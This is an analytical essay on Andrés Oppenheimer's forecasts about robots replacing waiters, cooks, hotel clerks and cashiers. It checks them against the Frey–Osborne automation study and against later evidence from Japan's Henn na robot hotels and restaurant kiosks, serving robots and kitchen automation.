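# Andrés Oppenheimer on robots in restaurants, hotels and shops

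## The book and its forecast for service jobs

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born columnist for the Miami Herald who writes mostly about Latin America. He was on the Herald team that won a Pulitzer Prize in 1987 for reporting on the Iran-Contra affair. In 2018 he published *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (roughly, "Every man for himself!"), a book about automation and the future of work. An English edition, *The Robots Are Coming!*, came out in 2019. The book also covers journalism, law, medicine and banking, but some of its boldest claims are about waiters, cooks, hotel desk clerks and supermarket cashiers.

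Oppenheimer worked as he had on three earlier books, travelling to research centres, interviewing the people he considered the leading authorities, and then drawing his own conclusions. He started in Oxford and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. For the Japanese leg, he began by booking a room at a hotel with robots at the front desk. This method makes for good scenes but a skewed sample, because a reporter who goes where the machines are newest spends little time in the ordinary restaurants and shops where most service workers are employed.

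Oppenheimer describes himself as a cautious optimist, but the prologue shows more caution than optimism. He wrote that what he learned on the trip both surprised and frightened him. Earlier technologies had wiped out whole industries and then created others with more jobs, but he saw no guarantee that this would happen again. He had few doubts that technological unemployment (job loss caused by machines or software doing work that people were paid to do) would be the most important issue of the coming decades. He was also suspicious of companies that automate and say they are creating new jobs for their staff, and wondered whether they were telling "fairy tales". Some of his evidence is loose, though. He blames Kodak's bankruptcy in 2012 on Instagram, a firm of 13 people, but Instagram was then little more than a year old and digital cameras had been replacing film for a decade. He went to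 Oxford for figures on particular occupations.

### How the Oxford study works

The figures come from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey, a Swedish economist, and Michael Osborne, an engineer who works on machine learning. Frey questioned Silicon Valley's belief that technology would keep improving everyone's life, and he asked Osborne for an algorithm to rank occupations by their risk of automation.

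They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. After merging some entries and dropping others, they had 702 occupations, which covered about 97% of US employment. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the task descriptions for 70 of these occupations and labelled each one 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do every task in the job, and 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.

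Then they took nine O\*NET ratings for each occupation, chosen to stand for things that machines did badly. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work space), two concern creativity (originality, fine arts), and four concern other people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others). On the 70 labelled examples they trained a classifier, a program that learns from sorted cases how to sort new ones. It computes a score *f* for each occupation, so that occupations with similar ratings get similar scores, and converts the score into a probability:

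P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The score is converted into an automation probability, which estimates how likely it is that an occupation could technically be automated, not how many people will lose their jobs. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2.75 gives 94%. The famous 47% is the share of US employment in occupations above 70%, which Frey and Osborne called high risk.

The researchers tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and checking it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own labels, and nobody could yet test the classifier against future automation.

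Osborne told Oppenheimer that his team had put waitresses among the occupations at lowest risk because they thought personal contact was essential to the job. The algorithm's results, he said, showed that they were wrong and that waitressing was routine work and very easy to automate. The appendix to *The Future of Employment* supports his account. It lists waiters and waitresses with a hand label of 0 (not automatable) and an automation probability of 94%. Only three other occupations labelled 0 had a probability above 50%: transport and storage managers (59%), maids and housekeeping cleaners (69%), and hunters and trappers (77%).

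The classifier could contradict one of its own training examples because Frey and Osborne assumed that some of the labels were mistakes, and built it to smooth over any label that did not fit the pattern in the rest. On the nine ratings, waiters evidently looked more like the jobs labelled 1. Frey and Osborne validated the classifier by its agreement with the hand labels, and by that test the waiter result is an error, but they interpreted it as a correction. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), they wrote that the algorithm "was proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016. A single chain, like any cafeteria, shows only that some people are happy to eat without a waiter.

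The ratings may also be unreliable here, because none of the nine measures the ability to carry hot plates across a crowded room. On average, the high-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity than the low-risk ones (36 against 22), but less originality (32 against 51) and less skill with other people, such as persuasion (32 against 48). So a job that is physically awkward but requires little invention or negotiation could easily look automatable.

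### The book's figures against the appendix

Oppenheimer quotes percentages for a long list of occupations. For restaurants, hotels and shops they compare with the study's appendix as follows.

| Occupation in the book | Oppenheimer's figure | Frey–Osborne automation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 97% | 97% |
| Shop salespeople | 97% | 92% (retail salespersons) |
| Waiters | "up to" 97% | 94% |
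| Receptionists | "up to" 97% | 96% (receptionists and information clerks); 94% (hotel desk clerks) |
| Cooks | 96% | 96% (restaurant cooks); 81% (fast-food cooks); 10% (chefs and head cooks) |
| Hotel concierges | 96% | 21% |

Oppenheimer's figures for cashiers and restaurant cooks match the study's, his "up to" covers waiters and receptionists, and his figure for shop salespeople is only five points off. His 96% for concierges is far too high. The researchers had labelled concierges as safe, and the classifier also rated them that way. Translation may partly explain the error, since the Spanish *conserje* can also mean the person at the front desk, and Oppenheimer uses it that way when he describes the robots at his Japanese hotel. But the study gives desk clerks 94%, so 96% is wrong on that reading too. He similarly gives librarians 99%, which is the study's figure for library technicians,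 while its figure for librarians is 65%.

The study's estimates for cooks vary widely by type of job. Besides the three in the table, it has separate entries for short-order cooks (94%), cafeteria cooks (83%) and cooks in private households (30%). Right after the waiter figure, Oppenheimer adds that robots will very soon replace many chefs too, which is close to the opposite of what Frey and Osborne found. Strangely, fast-food cooks, whose work is about as standardised as cooking gets, score fifteen points below restaurant cooks, though differences of that size probably don't mean much.

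### From "at risk" to "will disappear"

On the first page of the prologue, Oppenheimer uses Frey and Osborne's study to say that 47% of US jobs are at risk of being replaced by robots and computers. Three pages later, he writes that according to the same study, 47% of today's jobs "will disappear in the coming years". In the first chapter he returns to "could disappear", but he turns the study's figures for individual occupations into chances of disappearing, such as 97% for cashiers. Frey and Osborne had written that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated."

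Osborne and Frey deserve some of the blame, however, because a careful journalist could have read their study as a forecast. In 2018 they insisted that it "wasn't even a prediction" and had nothing in it about pace. Yet in *The Future of Employment* they had written that the probabilities could serve as "a rough timeline", with the high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

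The forecast's dates are also unclear. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 of an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", which would end between 2023 and 2033. Oppenheimer turned this into "the next 15 or 20 years". That period ends between 2028 and 2033 if counted from the study, or between 2033 and 2038 if counted from 2018, as a reader of the book that year might have done. As of December 2026, only the earliest of these dates, 2023, has passed, so it is too soon to call the forecast false, but one can already ask whether things are heading in the direction it predicted.

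### Oppenheimer's doubts

Oppenheimer found the ranking "somewhat ruthless" and objected to Frey and Osborne that waiters offer human warmth and have to improvise. He asked them how a machine would deal with a diner who wants to swap one dish for another.

They answered him by citing the history of farming. Agriculture employed 60% of Americans in 1850, less than 5% in 1970 and about 2% at the start of this century. The country had 12 million farmers in 1910 and 700,000 in 2010, while its population tripled. Living standards still rose, because people moved into other work. They asked why robots and artificial intelligence should be any different.

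Oppenheimer called this a good point. The farming story shows that a very common occupation can shrink to almost nothing without mass unemployment, which is reassuring about the economy as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a machine can handle a diner who changes her mind. The decline in farming also took more than a century, far longer than the forecast's 15 or 20 years. Oppenheimer added that scepticism is a poor guide to the future, since ten years earlier he would have thought anyone who promised him Siri or the navigation app Waze was mad. But Siri and Waze are inventions that worked, and the ones that flopped are harder to remember.

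Oppenheimer also got a rule of thumb from Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher with a doctorate in computational neuroscience. Half joking, Sandberg told him that if you can easily explain your job, a machine can do it, and if you can't, it can't. Oppenheimer took this fairly literally and concluded that if you can list your tasks in detail and most of them are predictable, an algorithm or a robot will replace you sooner or later.

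The rule works better for office work than for restaurant work. Anyone can explain in one sentence how to clear a table, but the explanation leaves out the seeing and grasping, which people do without thinking and robots find hard. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that robots still struggled to identify objects in a cluttered scene and to handle irregular ones, and that engineers were unlikely to solve these problems fully within a decade or two.

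### Tasks and occupations

The best-known objection to the study came from three economists in Germany. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn argued that machines take over tasks, such as taking an order, and that Frey and Osborne were wrong to assume that whole occupations are automated. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, and most workers in "high-risk" occupations also do some that are hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

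Arntz and colleagues redid the estimate using an international survey of adults that records what individual workers do on the job, so two people with the same job title could have different risks. The estimated share of automatable US jobs fell from 47% to 9%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The researchers added that even the 9% was not a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates some jobs.

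Osborne and Frey replied that this model was not really based on tasks, because it also used each worker's sex, education, age and income. By its logic, a female taxi driver with a PhD is safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a cab for decades. That objection seems fair. They also found it hard to believe that work varies much within an occupation, but this argument is weak for waiters, since serving in a roadside diner and serving a ten-course tasting menu are quite different. Their point that firms can simplify a job until a machine can do it is strong for restaurants, where an ordering screen doesn't need to imitate a waiter if customers are willing to enter their own orders. Neither side had new evidence on what machines could do, and according to Osborne and Frey, both estimates rest on the same 70 hand labels.

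Wages may matter more than any of this. Frey and Osborne found that the lowest-paid jobs have the highest probability of automation. But in the limitations section of the same paper, they warned that firms may adopt labour-saving machines only where cheap labour is scarce or capital is cheap, and that they had not accounted for wages or capital prices. So although waiters, cooks and cashiers are among the easiest workers to replace in theory, firms have among the least to gain from replacing them. An undated set of slides, apparently Osborne's and also called *The future of employment*, reaches much the same conclusion for Britain. It forecasts that demand for waiters will rise "despite automatability", partly because they are cheaper than robots and customers pay extra to be served by a person.

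Frey and Osborne revisited their study in 2023, when GPT-4 was the state of the art. According to a summary by the Oxford Martin School, their research institute, they thought generative AI had widened the scope of automation, especially for work that people can do remotely. They expected physical work to be automated more slowly, because mistakes there have worse consequences, except where engineers could simplify the surroundings. Fortune (2023) reported the same contrast, between automated warehouses and the open road.

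The new paper's outlook for service jobs is noticeably better than that of the 2013 ranking, which gave all waiters a 94% risk of automation. Frey now held that meeting in person keeps its value and that long-standing relationships would stay with humans, but also that the more transactional a relationship is, the more prone it is to automation. A waiter's work is in person and often transactional, so the two rules point to opposite conclusions. By Frey's newer reasoning, a waiter in an airport restaurant is more at risk than one who knows the regulars by name.

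## Robot-staffed hotels in Japan

Frey and Osborne gave hotel desk clerks an automation probability of 94%. H.I.S., a Japanese travel company, tried to do without them when it opened the first Henn na Hotel in 2015 at Huis Ten Bosch, a Dutch-themed amusement park near Nagasaki. Guinness World Records recognised it as the world's first robot-staffed hotel, according to *Travel Tech Tokyo*, a page from the Tokyo government's Tokyo Updates. The name sounds like "strange hotel", though the company says it means a hotel that keeps changing.

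The Taiwanese broadcaster PTS reported that a second hotel opened near Tokyo's Disney park in March 2017, with 140 robots of nine types. Oppenheimer stayed at this hotel.

### Oppenheimer's night

Two huge robot dinosaurs in green concierge hats stood at the front desk, swinging their heads and growling. No person was in sight. The chain's other branches had robots that looked like men and women, but this hotel used dinosaurs to please children on their way to Disney. Even the fish in the lobby aquarium were plastic, with motors inside.

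One of the dinosaurs told Oppenheimer in a hoarse voice to choose his language on a tablet, then lay the first page of his passport on another tablet and press start. He entered his name and address and signed. A machine like a small cash dispenser next to the dinosaur took his credit card and issued a plastic key and a receipt with his room number. The dinosaur then raised its arms and announced that registration was complete.

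Partway through, Oppenheimer had tried to make conversation with the dinosaur. When he asked its name, it growled, and when he asked again, it growled for longer. He asked whether it was angry, and the voice told him to wait for an assistant. Within seconds, a uniformed woman came out of a door behind the desk. She explained, in all seriousness, that the dinosaurs were new to the job and could so far only handle check-in and check-out.

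In room 611 Oppenheimer found Tapia, an egg-shaped voice assistant the size of a football, with two cartoon eyes on a screen. It greeted him by name and offered games, news, weather and music. When he asked, it turned on the television and switched off the lights. When he told it that it was very pretty, it thanked him and said it hoped he didn't say that to other robots. He attributed this reply partly to experience, because Japanese experts had told him that robots learn from every interaction. A likelier explanation is that Tapia had more scripted replies than the dinosaurs.

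The hotel had no restaurant, only vending machines, so Oppenheimer bought his dinner from one. He paid and pressed the picture of a noodle dish, and a box dropped into a microwave inside the machine. He thought the noodles tasted awful.

He knocked on the little door downstairs and talked to the assistant, Saki Kato. She and the manager were the only staff on duty that night, though the hotel's 100 rooms were nearly full. Cleaners came in during the day, and robots did almost everything else, including cleaning the floors and windows. The hotel also had people to repair the robots, she added with a mischievous smile, because they often stopped working and needed reprogramming.

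Oppenheimer paid about $400 for a room with hardly any space between the bed and the wall, and moved to another hotel the next day. He thought the dinosaurs did the same job as a tablet programmed for check-in, only more entertainingly, and that Tapia was not very different from Siri on his phone.

### From one hotel to many

Even so, Oppenheimer left with little doubt that many hotels would soon be robotised. He guessed that other hotels had held back because they feared guests would find machines cold. Henn na had solved that by making check-in fun and charged extra for the novelty, so others might copy it. He also thought competitors would struggle to resist running 100 rooms with two employees, some cleaners and a few robots, which need no holidays or raises. The chain had announced nine more hotels for 2018, six in Tokyo and three in Osaka, and planned to eventually have 100 worldwide.

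The point about price is weak, because Henn na began as a budget hotel. Toyokeizai Online's *Hidden Ambitions in a Robot Hotel* reports that a single room at the first one cost 7,000 yen, compared with 40,000 yen at three other hotels on the same site. Hideo Sawada, who ran H.I.S., told The Worldfolio that he had the idea while living in a five-star hotel, where high wages and utility bills pushed up room prices. Across the river from Oppenheimer's hotel, another branch with dinosaurs at the desk had rooms from 9,000 yen (£60), according to Stylist's *Check into a cutting-edge Japanese hotel run by robots*. The $400 price of Oppenheimer's room probably had more to do with Disney and the date than with robots.

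Having only two employees is also less impressive than it sounds, because budget hotels don't need many people at night anyway, and Oppenheimer doesn't say how many cleaners or repairers there were. To find out how much labour the robots saved, we would need to count everyone's hours over a whole day and compare the total with that of an ordinary hotel of the same size.

Sawada's own expectations went much further. In 2015 he told the Guardian that he wanted robots to make up 90% of his staff, according to Gizmodo's *Robots Ruin Robot Hotel*. Alana Semuels reported in The Atlantic's *Iron Chefs* (2018) that he guessed 70% of the jobs at Japan's hotels would be automated within five years, or by early 2023. He reckoned that a robot would pay for itself in one to two years because it can work around the clock. Sawada was promoting a hotel chain at the time, and he didn't explain where the 70%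 came from.

### The removals of 2019

In January 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the original hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots, many because they created work. An excerpt from the article appears in Low's *The World's First Robot Hotel Is Looking For A Few Good Humans* (2019).

Most of the removed machines were probably Churi, a doll-shaped assistant that sat in every room. Hotel Management Network lists only five other removals: two velociraptors at check-in, two luggage carriers and the main concierge robot. Churi couldn't answer simple questions, such as when the theme park opened. It also mistook snoring for speech and woke guests up. Guests who were used to Siri or Alexa found this frustrating.

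Staff had to come out to the front desk to copy foreign guests' passports. The desk robots also couldn't answer questions about local attractions or getting to the airport, according to Best Practice AI, though answering such questions is a large part of a concierge's job. Futurism reported in *Japan's Robot Hotel Just Laid Off Half Its Robots* that the luggage carriers broke down when they got wet and could reach only about a quarter of the rooms. Blooloop quotes an employee who told the Journal that work was easier now that guests weren't constantly calling about robot problems.

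Oppenheimer had already described much of this. In his account, the robots keep breaking down, and a single unexpected question brings out a human employee. The hotel he described had dealt with the passport problem by adding a scanner rather than improving the robot dinosaur. According to the law firm Reed Smith, H.I.S. still kept robots where it found them effective.

The Tapia robots had a security flaw. Anyone staying in a room could set up its Tapia, which faced the bed, to stream video, and then watch later guests from elsewhere. A guest warned H.I.S. about the flaw in July 2019, apparently without result, and described it on Twitter in October. Security Affairs reports that H.I.S. acknowledged the flaw on 16 October and that it affected the 100 Tapias at the hotel near Disney where Oppenheimer had slept. The company apologised and modified the robots. It had found no evidence that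 a guest had used the flaw to spy on anyone, according to the Tokyo Reporter.

### The chain in 2025 and 2026

The chain kept growing, but far more slowly than Sawada had hoped. Around 2017, Business Destinations reported that he planned 100 more robot hotels within five years. Japan had 10 by October 2019, so the nine that Oppenheimer expected in 2018 can't all have opened on time. An undated Tokyo Updates page reports 20 in Japan and one each in Seoul and New York, and SoraNews24 (2025) also put the total at over 20.

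The New York hotel had a mechanical Tyrannosaurus in the lobby when it opened in October 2021, but people did the work because the service robots weren't yet available in the US (Diskin, 2021).

SoraNews24's account of a night at the branch near Haneda Airport is much like Oppenheimer's. Guests choose between two dinosaurs and a humanoid, which greet them in any of four languages. They enter their name on a touch panel, take a card key from a ticket machine and can phone for a human if something goes wrong. At check-out they put the key in a terminal and the dinosaur bows. The standard room had no robot in it. The night cost 6,740 yen, or about $43, after a small discount.

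Some branches have replaced the robots at reception with holograms of samurai, ninja or anime characters. A hologram can't carry a bag or hand over a key, so it serves as entertainment, separate from the check-in machine. The chain is also adding themed rooms. In April 2026 it opened its 56th, a tribute to spicy cod roe, and extended its Guinness record for the most such rooms, according to Washinmura (2026).

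People still do most of the physical work. A Telegraph article excerpted in Mark's *The hotels hiring robots to cut their wage bills* (2026) described a Tokyo branch where robots handle greetings, check-in and tourist information while a "small army" of humans tidies the bedrooms, waters the plants and deals with mishaps. Managers have claimed that robots could eventually cut labour costs by 75%. If the chain built around robots still needs that many people in 2026, Sawada's forecast of 70% for all Japanese hotels by 2023 was almost certainly far too high.

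### Robots and plain self-check-in

A self-check-in kiosk finds the booking, records the guest's details, takes payment and issues a key. Guests who check in by phone do most of this before they arrive, then open the door with a code or the phone. Oppenheimer in effect used a kiosk with a dinosaur next to it. The dinosaur made check-in more fun but needed maintenance.

Sawada wanted the robots to be fun from the start. Before the first hotel opened, he told Bloomberg that a robot receptionist who laughs and talks wouldn't be much fun alone, so his team was adding a dinosaur. That makes sense for families at a theme park, but other hotels can buy just the kiosk, and some guests may prefer it. In April 2026 a hotel in Naha, on Okinawa, reopened under a "non-contact" brand that advertises an efficient stay to business travellers and tourists, according to Washinmura's *Smile Smart Inn Naha Kume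 Rebrands and Opens on Monday, April 20* (2026).

Oppenheimer was right that a tablet could do the dinosaur's job, but this undercuts his conclusion. If a tablet is enough, hotels can automate the front desk without becoming robot hotels. This may make little difference to the clerk, since a kiosk can take over the same tasks as a robot. A kiosk doesn't replace cleaners or repair staff, though, and someone still has to answer the phone when the machine rejects a passport.

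Robots have a clearer advantage in delivering items. When Semuels wrote, a delivery robot called Botlr was bringing towels and toiletries to guests in dozens of US hotels, although it was out of order when she visited one of them. Panduro (2026) reported in *Kina åbner hotel kun med robotter som personale* that room-service robots are now common in hotels in many large Chinese cities. This partly supports Oppenheimer's forecast, though the robots that spread were delivery machines, not receptionists.

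Panduro focuses mainly on a more ambitious project, a 44-room hotel in Guangdong province where robots are to do everything, including the cooking and cleaning. It is due to open in 2027. Making beds and scrubbing bathrooms will be much harder for robots than check-in, because every guest leaves the room in a different state.

### Labour shortage and jobs

Oppenheimer presents the robots as workers who never ask for a raise, which suggests that hotels want to get rid of their staff. His account of Henn na leaves out another motive, the difficulty of hiring. Sawada told Semuels, when Japanese unemployment was 2.8%, that robots make sense in a country where "it's hard to find employees". A manager at one of the Tokyo branches told Tokyo Updates that the number of hotel workers was falling while plenty of foreign tourists were arriving, though he also mentioned cutting labour costs and standing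 out from competitors.

Japan's labor shortage is real and long-term. In *Tierra fértil para los robots*, International Monetary Fund staff members Schneider, Hong and Le (2018) reported that the country's population had fallen by a record 264,000 in 2017. They expected the number of people aged 15 to 64 to shrink by about 24 million by 2050, with too little immigration to make up for it.

This matters for the claim that robots displace workers. If a hotel installs a kiosk because nobody applied for the night shift, there is one job fewer, but nobody has been put out of work. In a simulation for the G20 countries, Schneider and colleagues found a risk of unemployment and lower wages while automation spread. When they ran it for Japan alone, with its shrinking workforce, even automation that fully replaced labour could raise wages and growth. They also calculated that local employment and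 pay had risen in Japanese prefectures with more factory robots, whereas a similar analysis of US data had found the opposite. The Japanese finding is a correlation and concerns factories, so it is only indirect evidence about hotels.

A labour shortage doesn't protect everyone. Schneider and colleagues noted that many Japanese women work in temporary or part-time jobs that are easier to automate. Sawada also planned to cut existing posts as well as fill gaps. He told Nikkei, in *Japan theme park to replace a third of staff with robots*, that he would reduce the staff of Huis Ten Bosch from about 1,200 to about 800 by around 2021 and move the others to growing parts of the group. Oppenheimer suspected that this kind of promise was a fairy tale. It is easier to believe in a country short of workers than in Europe or the US, where surging labour costs are the main reason hotels are now reconsidering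 robots, according to the Telegraph's article.

The employment figures are too broad to settle the question. When Semuels was writing, US restaurants and hotels employed 13.7 million people, 38% more than in 2000, but that total includes cooks, waiters and cleaners as well as desk clerks. An indirect sign of change comes from Japan, where the tourism ministry stopped grouping hotels and inns by number of employees in its survey of overnight stays and switched to number of rooms (MLIT, 2026). The ministry explained that places with more employees used to have more guests, but that this link had weakened. Unmanned front desks could have weakened it, but so could hotels hiring outside firms to clean their rooms.

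## Ordering, serving and cooking in restaurants

Oppenheimer first noticed restaurant automation in 2016, at a Miami branch of Panera, a fast-food chain with more than 1,800 US branches. Five self-order kiosks stood just inside the door. They were small metal towers topped with tablets, on which customers could choose and pay for food without speaking to staff. He scrolled through photos of the dishes, confirmed his order and paid by card. The screen displayed a thank-you message with his name, which puzzled him until he realised the machine had read it off his card. A screen on the wall listed the waiting customers in order, so nobody had to call them. A server at a counter opposite the kiosks could also take orders, but few customers went to her.

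Industry spokespeople told Oppenheimer that restaurants were automating mainly to please their customers, not to cut costs. They said younger diners in particular didn't want to wave at a waiter or wait ten minutes for the bill. Restaurants would rather say this than admit to cutting staff, although the neglected counter at Panera fits their explanation. Oppenheimer concluded that restaurants were reducing their number of waiters, who now only had to carry the food, and that robots or conveyor belts could soon do that too. Panera is a poor example of this, because he ordered near the entrance and fetched his own food, so the kiosks did a cashier's job rather than a waiter's.

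Oppenheimer had better examples in Japan, where belts already carried the food. He ate at several automated sushi chains that, he wrote, had no receptionists, waitresses or cooks. His main example was Hamazushi (spelled "Hamazuchi" in the book), which had 454 branches. Pepper, a doll-like white plastic robot with big black eyes, assigned the tables. Each table had a tablet for ordering and a tap with hot water for tea. A few minutes after he ordered, the tablet played a tune and announced that the dish was on its way. The dish came along the belt with a card showing the table number. Customers also paid on the tablet.

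### A waiter's job, task by task

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waiters and Waitresses* lists nine typical duties, from explaining the day's specials to clearing tables. Most fit under five headings. Suppose two people, one of them allergic to shellfish, have dinner at a restaurant that has all the machines now in use.

| Task | What a machine can do | What staff still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
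| Greeting | Assign a table on a screen | Help anyone with a special request |
| Taking the order | Show the menu, record choices and send them to the kitchen | Answer questions that the menu doesn't cover |
| Carrying | Bring dishes by belt or wheeled robot | Load the dishes and clear the table |
| Billing | Add up the bill and take a card | Take cash, correct mistakes and check ages for alcohol |
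| Handling problems | Call a member of staff | Almost everything |

Suppose a guest with an allergy wants a different sauce. If someone has programmed the swap as an option, a tablet handles it better than a forgetful waiter would. But if she also wants to know whether the kitchen fries the chicken in the same oil as the prawns, she needs a person who knows or can go and ask. The Bureau notes that servers may go over possible allergens with the chefs before a shift. Oppenheimer put a similar question to Frey and Osborne about a diner who wants to swap a dish. Whether a tablet can handle such a request depends on whether anyone foresaw it.

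The restaurant still needs some waiters because problems can come up at any time, but each one can look after more tables. Restaurants will therefore probably employ fewer waiters. Some meals involve no contact with staff. A traveller writing in Santé Magazine's *Future Foods This Month* ordered breakfast in Japan on a screen, received it from a robot with a cat's head and fetched the drinks. The writer spoke no Japanese and was glad not to have to order in English.

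Pepper hasn't lasted as a greeter, and SoftBank stopped making it in 2020. Oppenheimer had reckoned it cost less than a Japanese receptionist's annual salary and would work for many more years. He admitted it didn't always work well but was sure it would in time. According to Gizmodo's *Restaurant robots to the rescue*, restaurants had already tried robots in the 1980s, and those didn't last either. A plain screen can do the useful part of the job, as with the dinosaurs at the Henn na Hotel.

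### Ordering by screen

Kiosks have spread much further. McDonald's brought in touchscreens in 2016 to shorten waiting times, but customers with cash still had to pay at the counter. The company took eight years to test kiosks that accept cash and give change, according to McGraw Hill's *McDonald's Tests Cash-Enabled Ordering Kiosks* (2024). Franchisees, who run 95% of its more than 14,000 US restaurants, could choose whether to install them, and only 2% had done so. Those restaurants stopped showing the full menu on the screens behind the counter and used them to encourage customers to order by app or kiosk. So customers' preference for screens isn't entirely spontaneous, since a restaurant can make the counter less convenient.

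The best evidence on staffing is a CNN report from September 2024, carried by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO. According to the report, a trade publication wrote in 1999 that McDonald's was developing an electronic system that might eventually replace some of its order-takers. Instead, customers ordered more at the kiosks than at the till, which made more work for the kitchen, and restaurants moved staff to other tasks, such as handing over pickup orders. Kiosks also make it easier to change prices. Increasing sales is therefore another motive for installing kiosks, one that the spokespeople didn't mention to Oppenheimer.

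Temple University researchers found that customers who know a queue is forming behind them at a kiosk may feel anxious and order fewer items than they would from a cashier, according to Restaurant Business' *Long lines at kiosks can stress customers, study finds*. A restaurant with too few kiosks could therefore lose some of the extra sales that kiosks bring.

Newser's *Fast-Food Kiosks Didn't Usher in the Future Some Feared*, a summary of the CNN report, adds that staffing in fast-food and fast-casual restaurants was 3% higher in 2024 than before the pandemic. Jobs didn't collapse, but kiosks may still save labour, since chains open new branches and might have needed even more staff to handle their sales without kiosks. Settling this would require comparing hours worked with and without them, as it would for the robots at the Henn na Hotel.

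### Ordering by voice

At a drive-through, customers can't easily reach a touchscreen, so chains have tried software that turns speech into text, matches the words to menu items, reads the order back and sends it to the kitchen. An employee can take over when the software fails.

McDonald's ended a voice-ordering trial with IBM at more than 100 US restaurants in 2024. Customers had posted videos of absurdly wrong orders. Other chains carried on. CXM's *AI and kiosks are taking over your favourite drive-thrus* reports that a 2025 study of nine chains found voice systems were 12 seconds quicker than human order-takers. QSR Magazine, a trade publication, and Intouch Insight, a company that measures customer service for restaurants, conducted the study. The chains included Wendy's, Taco Bell and Bojangles, according to Kiosk Marketplace.

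Saving twelve seconds per car adds up when there is a queue. It doesn't necessarily eliminate a job, because the employee taking orders over the headset is often also taking payments or packing bags.

### Carrying the food

A serving robot is basically a set of shelves on wheels. Staff load the dishes and enter a table number. The robot then follows a stored map of the room, using sensors to avoid people and chairs. At the table, the diner or a waiter takes the dishes off, so the robot never has to grip a plate, which is the hardest part of the job.

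Skylark, Japan's largest operator of family restaurants, had about 3,000 of these robots in about 2,100 restaurants by the end of 2022, so Oppenheimer's prediction on this point quickly proved right. The belts he described have also reached the US. The Columbian describes a sushi restaurant in Lynnwood, near Seattle, where customers use an iPad to order from more than 90 kinds of sushi. A small monorail brings food along one side of the table, and a robot called Peanut brings it down the aisle on the other side, then prompts diners to tap its screen to confirm delivery.

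Fortune (2023) interviewed a US restaurant owner named Zhai, who needed only three people for work that five or six used to do. He said a robot cost about $15,000 and an employee $5,000 to $6,000 a month. He had at least three robots, including one for dirty dishes. If he had exactly three, they cost $45,000 and saved him $10,000 to $18,000 a month, so they paid for themselves in about three to five months.

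Most restaurants would probably save less. Median pay for US waiters in 2025 was $35,230 a year including tips, or about $2,900 a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. At that rate the same robots would take five to eight months to pay off, and longer if tips make up much of the pay, because the restaurant doesn't save those. That would still be a good investment if the robots really replace two or three people. But Zhai's is a single case, and he gave the figures himself.

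He also said the robots gave his remaining servers more time with customers, and so better tips. But Betzy Giron Reynosa, who worked with a robot at a sushi restaurant in Florida, told Fortune that you can't tell it to move and that some customers don't want to deal with it.

### Sushi machines and other kitchen robots

Oppenheimer's claim that the sushi restaurants had no cooks is wrong, or at least greatly exaggerated. A typical sushi machine presses cooked, seasoned rice into equal-sized blocks or spreads it into flat sheets for rolls. People still fill the machine, slice the fish and lay it on the rice. The Lynnwood restaurant works this way, with machines making the rice balls and sheets and humans "doing what robots can't do", according to The Columbian. The mistake is easy to make because diners at the belt see none of this work.

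The machine saves skilled work, because shaping rice by hand takes practice. But it does only one part of a chef's job, so calling it a chef is misleading.

H.I.S., the company behind the Henn na Hotel, tried a more theatrical approach at a restaurant near Nagasaki, where robots with arms performed short, predictable routines in view of the customers. One called Andrew stirred batter, poured it onto a grill and talked about how much it enjoyed its job. Others fried doughnuts, filled ice-cream cones and mixed a gin and tonic for the reporter from The Atlantic.

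Several companies have tried to build businesses around food-making robots without using them as entertainment. Zume, a Californian start-up, used robots to make pizza and planned to bake it in vans on the way to customers. It gave up pizza in 2020 and closed in 2023, despite a $375 million investment from SoftBank. Chowbotics made a cabinet that dispensed salads from canisters. The delivery company DoorDash bought Chowbotics in 2021 and shut it down the next year.

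Miso Robotics chose a narrower task for Flippy, a robot arm that lowers baskets of food into hot oil and lifts them out on time. McGraw Hill's *Restaurants Turn to Robots Amid Labor Shortage* (2022) reports that the burger chain Jack in the Box planned to test Flippy 2 at its fry station and another Miso machine, Sippy, at its drinks station. Frying suits a robot because the pieces of food are uniform and the basket has a handle, so the arm never touches the food.

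The Infinite Kitchen, used by the US salad chain Sweetgreen, moves bowls along a conveyor while machines add the ingredients. Staff still prepare the fresh food and look after customers, according to Verdict Foodservice. The system was in more than 20 restaurants when Sweetgreen agreed in November 2025 to sell Spyce, which developed it, to the food-delivery business Wonder. Sweetgreen had bought Spyce for $70 million in 2021 and sold it for $186.4 million, $100 million of it in cash and the rest in stock, according to Restaurant Business' *Sweetgreen completes sale of Spyce robotics business to Wonder*.

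Sweetgreen needed money after three consecutive quarters of falling sales at existing restaurants, and it will keep using the machines, according to Restaurant Dive. This sale therefore shouldn't count as another failure. Wonder told Food On Demand that it aimed to install the system in half of its new kitchens from 2027 and to extend it to fryers, ovens and woks. These are still only the buyer's plans, and the system has a small base of 20-odd restaurants. Automation also didn't save Sweetgreen from losses, so the cost of assembling salads evidently matters less than whether people want to buy them.

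### Why food is hard to handle

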